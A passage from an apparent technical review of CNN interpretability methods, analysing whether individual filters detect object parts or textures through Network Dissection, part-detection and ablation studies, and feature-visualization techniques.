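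The labelling can also hide texture filters, because nobody marked the stripes in ordinary photographs. For example, a filter that detects stripes might be active on a third of the zebra area in a set of photographs and on an equal area of fences and curtains. Its IoU with "zebra" would be one third divided by one and a third, or 0.25. If the filter is active on a fifth of the area of the images labelled "striped" and never in images of other textures, its IoU with "striped" is 0.20. Each filter receives only its highest-scoring label, so the method would record this one as an object detector.

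If people had outlined every striped area in the ordinary photographs, and the fences and curtains had as much striped area as the zebras, the filter would be active on a third of all the stripes and on nothing else. Its IoU with "striped" would then be 0.33, and its label would change to a texture even though the filter itself was the same. This makes the comparison of 23 texture filters with 16 part filters unreliable, and measuring the error would require texture labels drawn as carefully as the outlines of parts.

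### The interpretable CNN's overlap score

To test their retrained filters, Zhang and colleagues adapted Network Dissection into a score called part interpretability. They used images of six kinds of animal from Pascal VOC Part, a dataset with outlined body parts. They merged the outlines into five large parts for cats and dogs and four for each of the other animals. A cat's parts are the head, the torso (including the neck), the front legs, the back legs and the tail.

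The team kept the 0.5% rule for responses but calculated IoU separately for each image. A filter matches a part in an image if the IoU is above 0.2. For each part, the team took the images that show the part and calculated the share in which the filter matches it. The filter's part interpretability is its highest share for any part, and the network's score is the average over all its filters.

| Network | Ordinary | Interpretable |
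|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 | 0.654 |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 | 0.770 |
| VGG-M | 0.357 | 0.708 |
| VGG-S | 0.257 | 0.390 |

The average filter in the ordinary VGG-16 matched its best part in about half of the images that showed the part, compared with about three quarters in the interpretable version. The score rose for every combination of network and animal except VGG-S on sheep, where it fell from 0.287 to 0.251. When a single VGG-16 had to tell the six animals apart, the score rose from 0.710 to 0.938 with one classification loss and from 0.723 to 0.897 with another.

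Zhang and colleagues point out that a threshold of 0.2 is much stricter than one of 0.04. Two regions of equal size must share a third of their area to reach 0.2. But this is still lenient for large parts, because the images are cropped tightly around the animal.

Suppose that a cow's torso fills 40% of an image and that a filter for fur is active on half of the torso. The intersection is 20% of the image and the union is 40%, so the IoU is 0.5 and the filter counts as a torso detector in this image. It would still count if it were active on slightly more than a fifth of the torso. If the cow's head and legs filled another 20% of the image and the filter were active on the entire coat, the IoU would be 40 divided by 60, or 0.67. Even a filter that was active across the whole image would have an IoU of 0.4.

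The 0.5% rule doesn't prevent this, because the active area is much larger than the positions that pass it. The team drew a disc around each strong response to represent its receptive field, then merged the discs. A single disc inside the cow's torso would pass once it covered 8% of the image, which requires a diameter of about a third of the image's width. The interpretable CNN's mask makes such compact regions more likely. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that existing methods only approximate the receptive field's size, which they called a big problem for the score.

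The test images also have no labels for texture, so the method matches every filter to its best part and never to "fur". Network Dissection does compare filters with both part and texture labels, although the comparison is uneven. Without texture labels, a filter for a brown coat and a filter for the shape of a torso could get the same score, and both would count as evidence that filters represent parts.

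Small parts are a harder test of whether a filter represents a part or a texture. If a cow's head covers 6% of the image, a fur filter active on half the torso has no overlap with the head, and a filter active across the whole image has an IoU of only 0.06. High scores for heads would therefore be better evidence that filters represent parts than high scores for torsos. The published scores are averages across filters, each scored on the part it matches best, so they don't separate heads from torsos.

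### Location instability

The interpretable CNN's other score, location instability, uses landmarks such as the head instead of outlines. For each filter and landmark, Zhang and colleagues took the 100 images with the strongest responses, measured the distance between the filter's strongest response and the landmark as a fraction of the image's diagonal, and calculated the standard deviation of those distances. They then averaged the standard deviations over landmarks and filters, and a lower average is better.

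On 30 kinds of animal from the ILSVRC 2013 dataset, with the head and front legs as landmarks, the score for VGG-16 fell from 0.144 to 0.085. The scores for the other three networks fell by similar amounts, to about 0.09. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues argued that this score, unlike part interpretability, doesn't depend on the size of the receptive field and lets a filter do well by responding to something without a name, such as half of a head. They also noted that the score wouldn't work for a snake, because the distance between its head and tail varies.

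A filter with no connection to the animal provides a baseline for judging whether 0.085 is low. As another illustration, suppose that the image is square, the landmark never moves, and the filter's peak is equally likely to land anywhere. With the landmark at the centre, the distances between them have a standard deviation of 0.142 times the image's width, or about 0.10 of the diagonal. The score is about 0.20 with the landmark in a corner, and about 0.16 with it a quarter of the way in from two adjoining sides, roughly where a head might be.

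By this standard, the ordinary network's 0.144 is close to what random peaks could produce, and the interpretable network's 0.085 is better than any of the three. The comparison is rough because real landmarks move, but it suggests the retrained filters respond at more consistent positions than the ordinary ones.

However, a filter can peak at a consistent distance from a landmark without detecting a part. A filter that always peaked at the same position in the image, whatever was there, would score zero if the landmark never moved. If the head instead always lay on a straight line to one side of the peak, and its position varied evenly over 30% of the image's width, the standard deviation of the distance would be 0.087 of the width, or about 0.06 of the diagonal. The filter would still have a lower instability than the interpretable VGG-16, even though it detected nothing. Cropping the images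 around the animals makes the landmarks more likely to stay in similar positions.

The score has two further gaps. It uses only the strongest response in each image, so a filter could also respond widely elsewhere without changing its score. It also measures distance but not direction, so a peak that is above the head in one photograph and the same distance below it in the next would appear stable. Using several landmarks reduces the direction problem, but a texture filter with a steady peak, like the one for a lion's mane, would still look like a part filter.

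### What produced the improvement

The interpretable CNN combines an extra layer, a mask and a loss, and in 2018 Zhang and colleagues compared it only with networks that had none of the three. The paper's appendix contains proofs and pictures of filters but no experiment that tests the three separately. The text refers to supplementary materials for other changes to the networks' structure.

The 2019 paper includes such a comparison for location instability. These are the scores for the top layer of VGG-16, from networks that each learned to recognise one kind of animal:

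| Images | Ordinary | With extra ordinary layer | With mask but no loss | Full design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILSVRC animals | 0.144 | 0.121 | not reported | 0.085 |
| Pascal VOC Part | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| CUB200-2011 birds | 0.137 | 0.097 | not reported | 0.076 |

Adding one ordinary layer, with no mask and no new loss, accounts for about two fifths of the drop on the ILSVRC animals and about two thirds on the birds. On Pascal VOC Part, the mask accounts for the rest. The fall in the headline figure from 0.144 to 0.085 is therefore poor evidence that the loss taught filters to represent parts.

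The loss helped more in the lower of the two modified layers. The scores there for the ILSVRC animals were 0.142 for the ordinary network, 0.136 with the mask alone and 0.118 with both the mask and the loss. The total drop was still less than half that in the top layer.

Zhang and colleagues report no equivalent comparison for part interpretability, so the rise from 0.495 to 0.770 could come from the extra layer, the mask, the loss or some combination. The mask is an obvious candidate because they measured overlap after applying it.

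Accuracy changed in different directions depending on the task. When VGG-16 had to distinguish one kind of animal from random images, accuracy fell from 98.58% to 96.67% on the ILSVRC animals, from 98.66% to 95.39% on Pascal VOC Part and from 98.91% to 96.51% on the birds. On Pascal VOC Part, the error rate more than tripled, from 1.3% to 4.6%. Some of the responses that the mask removed may have held useful information about texture, but they may equally have come from second eyes and extra legs.

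The interpretable networks classified images of several animals more accurately than the ordinary ones. On the six Pascal animals, accuracy rose from 89.71% to 91.60% for VGG-16 and from 78.15% to 86.13% for VGG-S. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clearer filters early in training may make later learning easier. The extra layer, which the ordinary networks in this comparison lacked, could also have improved accuracy.

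The 2019 paper adds a test of single filters. The team tried to tell birds from random images using only the highest response of one filter, and averaged the accuracy over all filters. For VGG-16, the average was 72.1% with ordinary filters and 82.4% with interpretable ones. An interpretable filter is therefore better at detecting birds on average, but a filter that responds to feather texture would also do well on this test.

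### Later work on overlap

Independent replications of the interpretable CNN's scores are hard to find. Later studies have mostly examined Network Dissection's measure or its choice of images.

Network Dissection's labels depend heavily on the choice of images. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) applied the method with two sets of labelled images, ADE20k and Pascal. Of 123 neurons that responded strongly with both sets, 69 received very different labels. Only 7 of the 69 had an IoU above 0.04 with both concepts, which suggests that most of them were not detecting both. A label therefore describes how a filter responds to a particular collection of images, and a collection with few textures will tend to produce few texture labels.

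The IoU formula itself passed both checks in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025), a comparison of 18 measures of how well a description fits a neuron. The checks were whether a measure's score changed when a correct set of labels was made much too narrow, and whether it changed when the set was made much too broad. Only five measures passed both.

Their simplest example has six images, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that responds only to pets. "Pet" has an IoU of 1, "dog" 0.67, "animal" 0.5 and "cat" 0.33, so the correct description scores highest. If raters see only the three images that excite the neuron, they will accept "animal" as readily as "pet", because all three show animals. The raters in the Network Dissection check also saw only images that excited the neuron, so their 71% approval cannot rule out labels that are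 too general.

Oikarinen and colleagues present their checks as necessary but not sufficient for a measure to be reliable. IoU can separate "pet" from "animal" because the six images include animals that aren't pets, but it could not separate "torso" from "fur" in photographs where the two labels cover the same pixels. Part interpretability also counts an IoU of 0.21 and one of 0.95 equally as matches, so it loses IoU's penalty for regions that are much too large.

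Another proposal was to replace IoU with AUC, the probability that a random image showing a concept excites the neuron more than a random image without it. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) supports this with a neuron in a scene network for which "ocean" had an IoU of zero, although ocean images were among those that excited it most. But AUC was one of the measures that failed the checks by Oikarinen and colleagues, and it discards the location of the response, which matters most for a claim about parts.

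Other studies kept IoU and changed what they compared. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) measures overlap separately for several ranges of response, so a filter can have one label for its strongest responses and another for weaker ones. This helps with filters like the two that matched horses and paintings at one level and brown at another. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) replaces hand-drawn outlines with regions from a segmentation model that accepts concepts as words. If such a model outlines textures accurately, it could mark stripes or fur in ordinary photographs and so supply the texture regions that Broden lacks. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) splits IoU into components to analyse it but leaves the score unchanged.

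Another approach is to match each concept to a combination of filters instead of a single one. *How convolutional neural network see the world*, a 2018 survey, reports that weighted combinations of filters outline concepts better than single filters do. *Probing the Probes* (2025) likewise fits weights across all the filters in a layer to the labelled regions. As with the explanatory graph, a good result from either method would apply to the layer as a whole, not to any one filter.

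Some newer labelling methods don't use outlined regions. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) names neurons using CLIP, a model that matches images with text, which allows a far larger vocabulary. According to the paper, the method's main limitation is that it doesn't use the spatial information in a neuron's responses. The paper also acknowledges that simple terms cannot describe every neuron well. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) averages each feature map over all positions, then uses models that process both images and text to label filters in ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. A filter that responded to a cow's coat and one that responded to the outline of its torso could have the same average, and averaging discards the positions that might have distinguished them.

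## A direct test of filters against 105 labelled parts

A coarse feature map rarely fits the outline of an ear or a wheel, so an overlap score can miss a filter that reliably responds to one. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used a looser test. They counted a filter as a wheel detector if its feature map had a peak wherever a photograph showed a wheel, even if the peak was off-centre and the receptive field was much larger than the wheel. They studied ordinary networks that had not been trained to find parts. They also asked people to name what each filter responds to, and switched filters off to see which ones the networks relied on.

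### Turning filters into part detectors

The labels came from Pascal VOC Part, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues later used to score the interpretable CNN. The team drew a box around each outlined part, treated all the wheels of a car as one kind of part, and left out parts that were tiny or had ten or fewer examples. This gave 105 parts across 16 kinds of object, including animals, vehicles, people and bottles, with a cow's head and a horse's head counted as separate parts.

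Most of the results concern a version of AlexNet that had learned to classify ImageNet photographs and then to detect objects in Pascal photographs. For each part, the team showed the network only objects of the right kind, cropped to the object's bounding box and stretched to a fixed size. They tested each filter in four steps:

1. Treat every peak in the feature map as a possible detection, with the height of the peak as its score.
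2. Draw a box around the receptive field of that peak.
3. Move and resize the box using a formula fitted to that particular filter and part.
4. Discard duplicates, and count a box as correct if its IoU with a labelled box is at least 0.4.

A regression moves and resizes the box. It calculates the new position, width and height as weighted sums of 11 numbers: the two coordinates of the peak and the nine responses in the three-by-three block of cells around it. The team fitted the weights to peaks that lay inside a labelled part, and gave strong peaks more influence. If a filter always peaks at the top of a wheel, for example, the fitted regression shifts the box down and shrinks it to the size of a wheel.

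Average precision (AP) measures how well the resulting boxes detect the part. To calculate it, we rank all the boxes by score and, at each correct box, find the share of boxes so far that are correct. AP is the average of these shares, with a zero for each part the filter missed. Suppose a set of photographs contains four wheels, and a filter's boxes, from highest score to lowest, are right, right, wrong and right. The shares are 1, 1 and 3/4, and the missed wheel counts as zero, so the AP is 69%. False alarms lower the AP a great deal when they rank near the top, but only a little when their scores are low.

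For each part, the team found the filter with the highest AP in layer 5, the top convolutional layer. These highest APs averaged 6.1% over the 105 parts with the raw receptive fields and 19.0% with regression.

Several filters might detect different views of the same part, so the team also searched for the best combination of filters. There are far too many combinations of 256 filters to try them all, so the team used a genetic algorithm. It began with 200 random sets of about five filters each and, over 100 rounds, selected, mixed and altered the sets, favouring those with a higher AP. The mean AP rose to 24.2%, and the combinations averaged about 19 filters. Taking the same number of filters with the highest individual scores gave only 18.8%, because those filters often detected the same aspect of a part. Using all 256 gave 9.2%, because the irrelevant filters added false alarms.

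### Covering a part without detecting it

The team counted a part as emerging in the network if the best combination in layer 5 had an AP above 30%, which they call a generous threshold. Of the 105 parts, 34 passed it. They also counted a part as covered if the combination found more than half of the part's examples, regardless of false alarms, and 71 parts met this criterion.

At least 37 parts were therefore covered but not reliably detected. A combination that found 60% of the examples of a part, with three false alarms for every correct box throughout the ranking, would have an AP of about 15%. It would cover the part, but most of its responses would be to something else. A third of the parts were not covered, even though this test makes coverage easy by counting every peak as a detection, however weak.

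Small parts did worst. These are the scores for some of them, with larger parts for comparison:

| Part | Best filter, layer 1 | Best filter, layer 5 | Best combination, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle body | 73.0% | 81.0% | 87.3% |
| Horse torso | 48.7% | 65.2% | 72.3% |
| Cow torso | 43.1% | 65.2% | 78.8% |
| Cat head | 16.8% | 53.9% | 59.1% |
| Bicycle wheel | 14.2% | 57.1% | 63.2% |
| Person's head | 6.6% | 58.2% | 58.2% |
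| Cat ear | 1.9% | 17.5% | 20.3% |
| Cat eye | 0.6% | 4.3% | 5.6% |
| Person's foot | 0.4% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Mean of all 105 parts | 9.0% | 19.0% | 24.2% |

The scores for layer 1 show how much the regression contributes. A filter there covers a patch of 11 by 11 pixels, which can hold an edge or a spot of colour but not a torso. Yet the best of these filters scored well over 30% on horse torsos, cow torsos and bottle bodies. Without regression, they scored zero on both kinds of torso. The team explains that the regression enlarges the filters' boxes to a suitable size. A torso also fills much of every crop, so a formula that starts from the position of a peak can place the box roughly correctly with little information from the filter.

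A score above 30% is therefore weak evidence that a filter represents a torso. A filter for brown fur would have peaks all over a cow's torso, and the regression would turn many of them into boxes of the right size. The paper gives scores for 27 of the 105 parts. Ten of those passed the threshold in layer 5, and three of the ten also passed it in layer 1 with a single filter. The corresponding figure for all 34 parts that passed is unknown, but a texture or an edge would probably be enough to detect some of them.

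Heads and wheels are much better evidence for part filters. The score for a person's head rose from 6.6% in layer 1 to 58.2% in layer 5, where a single filter did as well as any combination. Regression was available in both layers, so it cannot explain the increase. The filter may still respond to the texture of skin, since the dataset doesn't label textures, but it does find more than half of the heads. For other parts, such as a cow's head, the evidence is for groups of filters. The best single filter for a cow's head scored 24.6%, and it took a combination of 34 filters to pass.

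Much of the design favours the network. The crops remove most of the background, where false alarms would otherwise occur, and the test photographs come from the set the network was trained on. The paper describes no separate photographs for fitting the regression or choosing the combinations, so both may work better on the test photographs than on new ones. The low scores are therefore more informative than the high ones. Cat eyes reach only 5.6% even under these conditions, so the top layer of AlexNet probably has no good detector for them. One filter in layer 3 scored slightly higher for eyes, at 10.8%.

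### Depth, size and training

Parts emerged more strongly in higher layers. The mean score for combinations was 9.6% in layer 1, 14.4% in layer 2 and 24.2% in layer 5. The team repeated the test on AlexNets with different training and on VGG-16, where they used the top layer of each of the last three blocks:

| Network and training | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet then object detection | 19.1% | 21.1% | 24.2% |
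| AlexNet, ImageNet only | 20.0% | 21.5% | 23.2% |
| AlexNet, scenes only | 17.5% | 17.6% | 18.1% |
| AlexNet, object detection only | 14.5% | 16.2% | 18.2% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet then object detection | 12.9% | 21.5% | 26.1% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet only | 12.4% | 19.6% | 22.1% |

The network trained only on ImageNet scored almost as well as the one also trained on Pascal photographs, so testing on familiar photographs didn't help the original network much. The concern about the regression and the combinations remains.

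The scene network scored about six points lower in layer 5 and barely improved with depth. Lack of data is probably not the reason, since the scene network had trained on 2.5 million photographs, nearly twice as many as the ImageNet network. The team concludes that networks learn parts to the degree their task requires. This helps explain why Network Dissection found so few part filters in an AlexNet trained on scenes.

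Network depth alone made little difference. When trained only on ImageNet, the deeper VGG-16 scored slightly lower than AlexNet in the top layer. It did better after training on object detection, which the team thinks is because it recognises objects better.

A part's size mattered more than most of these differences. The correlation between a part's share of the object and its AP was 0.7. Some of that probably comes from the regression, which can place a large box more easily than a small one. Bicycle wheels, motorbike wheels and people's heads were among the exceptions, since they take up about 20% of the object but scored around 60%.

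### Naming what filters respond to

The list of 105 parts leaves out many others, such as the door handle of a car, so the team also had two expert annotators identify what the filters respond to. For each of the 256 filters in layer 5 and each of the 16 kinds of object, an annotator saw the ten photographs of that object that activated the filter most, with the active areas highlighted. If the highlights covered the same thing in at least seven of the ten, the annotator named it and classified it as a part, background or something else. The two annotators shared the 4,096 combinations of filter and object.

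On average, 7% of the filters (about 18 of 256) matched a part of a given kind of object. Another 3% matched background such as grass, road or sky, and 10% matched something else. These last were most often colours and textures, but also included pieces of parts, such as the area between a dog's eyes and nose, and combinations of parts, such as a bird's legs and beak. For 78% of the filters, the annotators found no consistent pattern.

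The 7% is an average for one kind of object at a time, so the share of filters that match a part of at least one kind could be higher. Eighteen matches for each of 16 kinds of object make 288 in total, which could involve the same 18 filters every time or, in principle, all 256. The team found that some filters responded to wheels on both cars and bicycles, while others matched a part of one animal and nothing recognisable on another.

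The same point applies to the 78%. A filter that detects wheels has nothing to detect in photographs of cats, so its ten strongest responses will probably be weak and unrelated, and the annotator will report no pattern. In the naming test by Zhou and colleagues, which used a mix of objects and scenes, around 60% of the filters in each layer had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of the regions. That share includes themes such as colours, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But filters in that test could respond to their preferred pattern in any kind of object, which probably explains much of the gap.

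The boundary between parts and textures was also less clear than it seems from the percentages. Annotators named some parts that the dataset lacked, including the bellies of cows and sheep, the grill of a car and the soil in a potted plant. Soil counts as a part of a potted plant because it has a name and a usual place, but it looks like a texture. A grill has a repeating grid, and a belly is mostly coat. Conversely, the area between a dog's eyes and nose went into the "something else" group, although it has a characteristic shape and place and lacks only a name.

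To check the annotations, the team had each of the two annotators repeat one kind of object from the other's half. Their answers matched 79% of the time, which the team considers high. But two people answering at random in the proportions above would agree about 62% of the time, mostly because both would answer that there was no pattern. The true share of part filters could easily be a few points higher or lower than 7%.

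One filter shows why the part names need to be read with care. It responded to wheels in photographs of cars, legs in photographs of cows and paws in photographs of cats, so it adds three matches to the total. The team thinks it responds to several things at once, perhaps because of some more abstract pattern that people don't notice. All three parts are low on the object and touch the ground, so the filter might respond to something at that boundary, such as a dark shape above a flat surface. Or it may respond to several unrelated things. Testing it on photographs of wheels, legs and paws lifted off the ground would help to decide between these explanations.

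People found 59 of the labelled parts, while the detection test found 34. The team suggests this is because a filter had to match the part only in its ten strongest photographs, and its weaker responses and the exact position of the box didn't count. They think earlier researchers overestimated the number of part filters for the same reason. People confirmed 24 of the 34 parts from the detection test. Four of the other ten were sides of vehicles, such as the left side of a bus, which are more views than parts. Another four were animal torsos, for which annotators preferred narrower names such as "back" and "belly".

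### Switching filters off

To measure how much each filter contributes to the network's decisions, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues replaced its feature map with zeros and recorded how far the score for the correct class fell:

$$\delta_j = \frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{i \in I} \left(s_i - s_i^{\,j}\right)$$

Here $I$ is the set of photographs of one object class, $s_i$ is the network's normal score for photograph $i$, and $s_i^{\,j}$ is its score without filter $j$. The team called a filter discriminative for that class if its $\delta_j$ was more than twice the standard deviation across the 256 filters.

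On average, 9 filters were discriminative for each class. Removing all of them at once lowered the average score by 48.6 from its normal value of 69.2, while removing the other 247 or so lowered it by 28.8. The few discriminative filters therefore did more than all the rest together, but the rest were far from useless. Different classes mostly relied on different filters, and 105 of the 256 were discriminative for at least one class. (That this equals the number of labelled parts is a coincidence.)

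The team then looked up what annotators had found for these filters. The published shares add up to slightly less than 100%:

| What the filter matched | All filters | Discriminative filters |
|---|---|---|
| A part | 7% | 40% |
| Background | 3% | 4% |
| Something else | 10% | 30% |
| No consistent pattern | 78% | 18% |

For a typical class, about 4 of the 9 discriminative filters (those that strongly affect the class's score) match a part of the object, as do about 14 of the other 247. A filter that matches a part is roughly nine times as likely to be discriminative as one that doesn't.

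The comparison between 7% and 40% exaggerates the special role of parts. A filter that strongly affects the score for "car" must respond to something in photographs of cars, whereas the full set of 256 includes many filters that detect nothing on a car. Among filters for which annotators found any pattern, the share that matched parts was 35% in the full set and 54% for discriminative filters, which is a much smaller increase. The "something else" group consisted most often of colours and textures in the full set, but mostly of pieces or combinations of parts among discriminative filters. These differences are the best evidence in the study that AlexNet relies on parts more than a simple count of its filters would suggest, although a filter for the texture of a dog's muzzle could still have been labelled "muzzle".

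The 18% of discriminative filters without a consistent pattern amount to one or two per class. Removing any one of them noticeably lowered the score, so their responses must carry useful information. They could respond to a pattern that has no name, to several patterns, or to one that isn't obvious from ten photographs. The annotators gave the same answer for such a filter as for one that responds at random, so the 78% of filters without a pattern doesn't measure how many filters produce noise.

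Later studies also found that classes depend heavily on a few filters. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured how much accuracy each class lost when single units were removed, and concluded that individual units carry information about particular groups of classes. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues removed units from the top convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on scenes. Removing the 20 units most important for "ski resort", out of 512, reduced the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 53.5% (guessing would give 50%). Accuracy over all scenes fell by less than one percentage point. With only those 20 units left, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%. The four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees, so the influential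 filters in this network matched whole objects and materials rather than object parts.

### Blacking out the parts

The team also removed parts from the photographs by setting the pixels of each labelled part to the average colour of the training images, then measured how far the score for the object fell. Wheels mattered most for bicycles, doors and wheels for cars, and windows for buses. Torsos mattered a great deal for horses and cows but less for cats and dogs, perhaps because photographs of pets are often close-ups of the face.

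As the team notes, the boundary of a blacked-out part remains visible, so a horse with its torso blacked out still has the outline of a horse. The large drop in the score therefore suggests that the network used what was inside the outline, which includes both the coat's texture and the body's inner contours. The flat patch could also have confused the network, since nothing like it appears in ordinary photographs.

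Parts whose removal lowered the score more also tended to have a higher AP in the detection test, with a correlation of 0.65. The team takes this as confirmation that networks learn the parts that help them to recognise objects. But larger parts did better on both measures. The correlation of size with the drop in score was 0.87, and its correlation with AP was 0.7. A partial correlation estimates how closely two measures are related once a third has been taken into account:

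$$\frac{0.65 - 0.7 \times 0.87}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.7^2)(1 - 0.87^2)}} \approx 0.12$$

After this adjustment for size, little of the relationship remains. Because the published figures are rounded, the adjusted correlation could be anywhere from about zero to a little over 0.2. Bicycle wheels and people's heads are small parts that do well on both measures, so the team's explanation may be right for them, but the overall correlation gives it little support.

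### Newer networks

The study covers AlexNet (2012) and VGG-16 (2014). As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published results from the 105-part test, or a comparable count of part filters, for a modern convolutional network such as ConvNeXt (2022), so it is unknown whether the figures of 34 parts and 7% of filters would be higher or lower for newer networks.

The closest later count for VGG-16 comes from Bau and colleagues, who matched the network's units with regions from an automatic segmentation model. Units in the top convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The number of parts was highest two layers lower, at 25. These figures can't be compared with the 7%, because they count distinct concepts rather than filters and the network was trained on scenes. But they suggest that looking only at the top layer may miss some part filters.

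*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) automatically labels the neurons in every layer of ResNet-50 and groups them into broader categories. Textures are more common in the early layers and higher-level concepts in the later ones, and "dog" alone accounts for more than 140 of 2,048 neurons. But the label "dog" doesn't distinguish a filter for dogs' heads from one for their fur. Automatic labels can also be unstable. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), one neuron's label varied between "python", "sculpture" and "reptiles" depending on how many images the method used.

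Other recent counts concern different kinds of unit. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) confirmed labels such as "skyscraper" and "pillow" for 32 of 64 neurons in a network based on InceptionV3, but these neurons were in a dense layer, where each unit takes input from the whole image and has no feature map. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) counted neurons that respond alike in separately trained transformers, a different type of network. Larger models had more of these shared neurons, but they made up a smaller fraction of the total. The shared neurons also became more selective as model size increased, while the others remained less selective.

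## Judging a filter by the images that excite it

The annotators who matched about 7% of filters to a part of a given kind of object looked at the ten photographs that excited each filter most. Researchers have long used such images, either collected from a dataset or synthesised, to decide what a filter represents, and much of the belief that filters represent object parts comes from them.

### Two ways to get the images

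Researchers run a large set of photographs through the network, rank them by how strongly a filter responds, and keep the top few. They often crop each one to the receptive field of the strongest response.

To synthesise an image, a program usually starts from random noise. It works out how a small change to each pixel value would affect the filter's response, then changes all the pixels in the direction that raises it:

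$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here $x$ is the image, $f(x)$ is the filter's response and $\eta$ sets the step size. The program repeats this step many times while the network's weights stay fixed. This method is called gradient ascent. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) explains that it can only be expected to find a local maximum. No small change to the resulting image would raise the response, but a completely different image might produce a higher one.

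Without further constraints, gradient ascent often produces high-frequency patterns that mean nothing to a person. *Probing the Probes* uses the usual remedy of randomly rotating, scaling and cropping the image after each step. Only patterns that survive these changes can build up. This makes the results look more natural, so some of that natural look comes from the method rather than the filter.

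The main argument for synthesising images is that they should separate the cause of a filter's response from whatever usually accompanies it. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear in photographs with dogs' faces, so the photographs that excite a filter most may not show which of the two it responds to. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) describe the hope that a synthesised image would make this clear by showing only an eye or a whole face. They then tested whether people can use the images in this way.

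### What Zeiler and Fergus saw

Zeiler and Fergus (2013) published an influential early set of such pictures in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They trained a network similar to AlexNet on ImageNet and chose filters at random from layers 2 to 5. For each filter, they showed the nine image patches that excited it most, alongside a projection of what had caused each response.

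The projection method keeps one response, sets all the others in its layer to zero, and runs the network's operations roughly in reverse until it reaches the pixels. Pooling keeps the largest response in each region but not its position, so the method records those positions on the forward pass and uses them on the way back.

Zeiler and Fergus saw corners and combinations of edges and colours in layer 2, and textures such as mesh in layer 3. Layer 4 showed dogs' faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 showed entire objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in varied poses. The clearest object parts were therefore in layer 4, one layer below the top. The nine patches for one layer 5 filter seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that the filter was responding to the grass in the background.

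These pictures are good evidence that some high-layer filters respond consistently to dogs' faces, but weaker evidence that the filters detect the shape of a face. The recorded positions come from the original photograph, so a projection resembles a piece of it. The eyes and nose may appear in the right arrangement partly because the photograph had them there.

Zeiler and Fergus checked their pictures by sliding a grey square across some photographs. They found that a filter's activity fell sharply when the square covered the region shown in its projection. In one photograph of a car, the most active filter in layer 5 responded to the lettering on the car, while the network's classification depended most on the wheel. A picture of the most active filter can therefore mislead readers about what the classification depends on.

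Zeiler and Fergus also tested whether the network matches up the same part in different photographs. In five photographs of dogs facing the camera, they covered the same eye or the nose and recorded which values in a layer rose and which fell. They then measured how often the direction of change differed between dogs. In layer 5, the disagreement was 0.067 and 0.069 for the two eyes and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for randomly chosen regions. They concluded that the layer establishes some correspondence between parts.

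But dogs' eyes look much alike, so covering one removes a similar pattern from every photograph, while random regions contain different things. A layer that detected dark, round spots surrounded by fur could produce a similar result without encoding where eyes belong on a face.

### How a few pictures mislead

The nine images that most excite a filter are only the top 0.018% of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. Suppose a mixed filter responds to cats' faces with a strength of about 10 and to the fronts of cars with about 8. All nine images may show cats, and a person who saw only those would reasonably call it a cat filter, without learning that it also responds to cars.

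Weaker responses also affect the network's output. According to Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, the highest range of activations accounts for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect. They add that the inputs that cause lower activations are often very different from the top images and cannot be reliably predicted from them.

Network Dissection's labels shifted towards colours and textures as the team counted weaker responses, and the appendix to *CLIP-Dissect* suggests a similar pattern. It samples images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% for the neurons that were easiest to interpret. The descriptions fit the top 0.1% well, but many images in the wider ranges were only slightly related to them. Descriptions of simple properties such as colours fit the wider ranges better. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because if only 50 of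 50,000 photographs show zebras, even a perfect zebra detector will have none left after the top 0.1%, while many more photographs will contain something brown.

The top images may also share a pose and a background. If all nine show sheep standing side-on in a field, more photographs of sheep won't help much in working out whether the filter responds to the fleece, the head, the legs or the grass. A photograph of a sheepskin rug would help, but it won't appear among the top images if whole sheep excite the filter slightly more.

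Synthesised images avoid the shared background but can still miss a second pattern that excites the filter. Gradient ascent moves towards whichever pattern it can reach from its starting point, so a filter that responds to both cats' faces and car fronts may yield an image of only one. *Feature Visualization* describes a way to generate several images for one filter while optimising them to differ from one another, which makes both patterns more likely to appear but doesn't guarantee it.

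The viewer can also introduce errors, by seeing a head in a patch of fur, a dark spot and a curved edge. This may have happened with the filter in *Feature Visualization* whose picture suggested a dog's head although the filter responded mainly to fur. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) calls this subjectivity a major limitation of the approach, since the people who inspect the pictures typically developed the method.

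### Networks built to produce false pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that a picture synthesised to excite a filter can be unrelated to the photographs that excite it. They modified GoogLeNet so that a unit responded to feathers in photographs, while gradient ascent on the same unit produced a picture of a doughnut.

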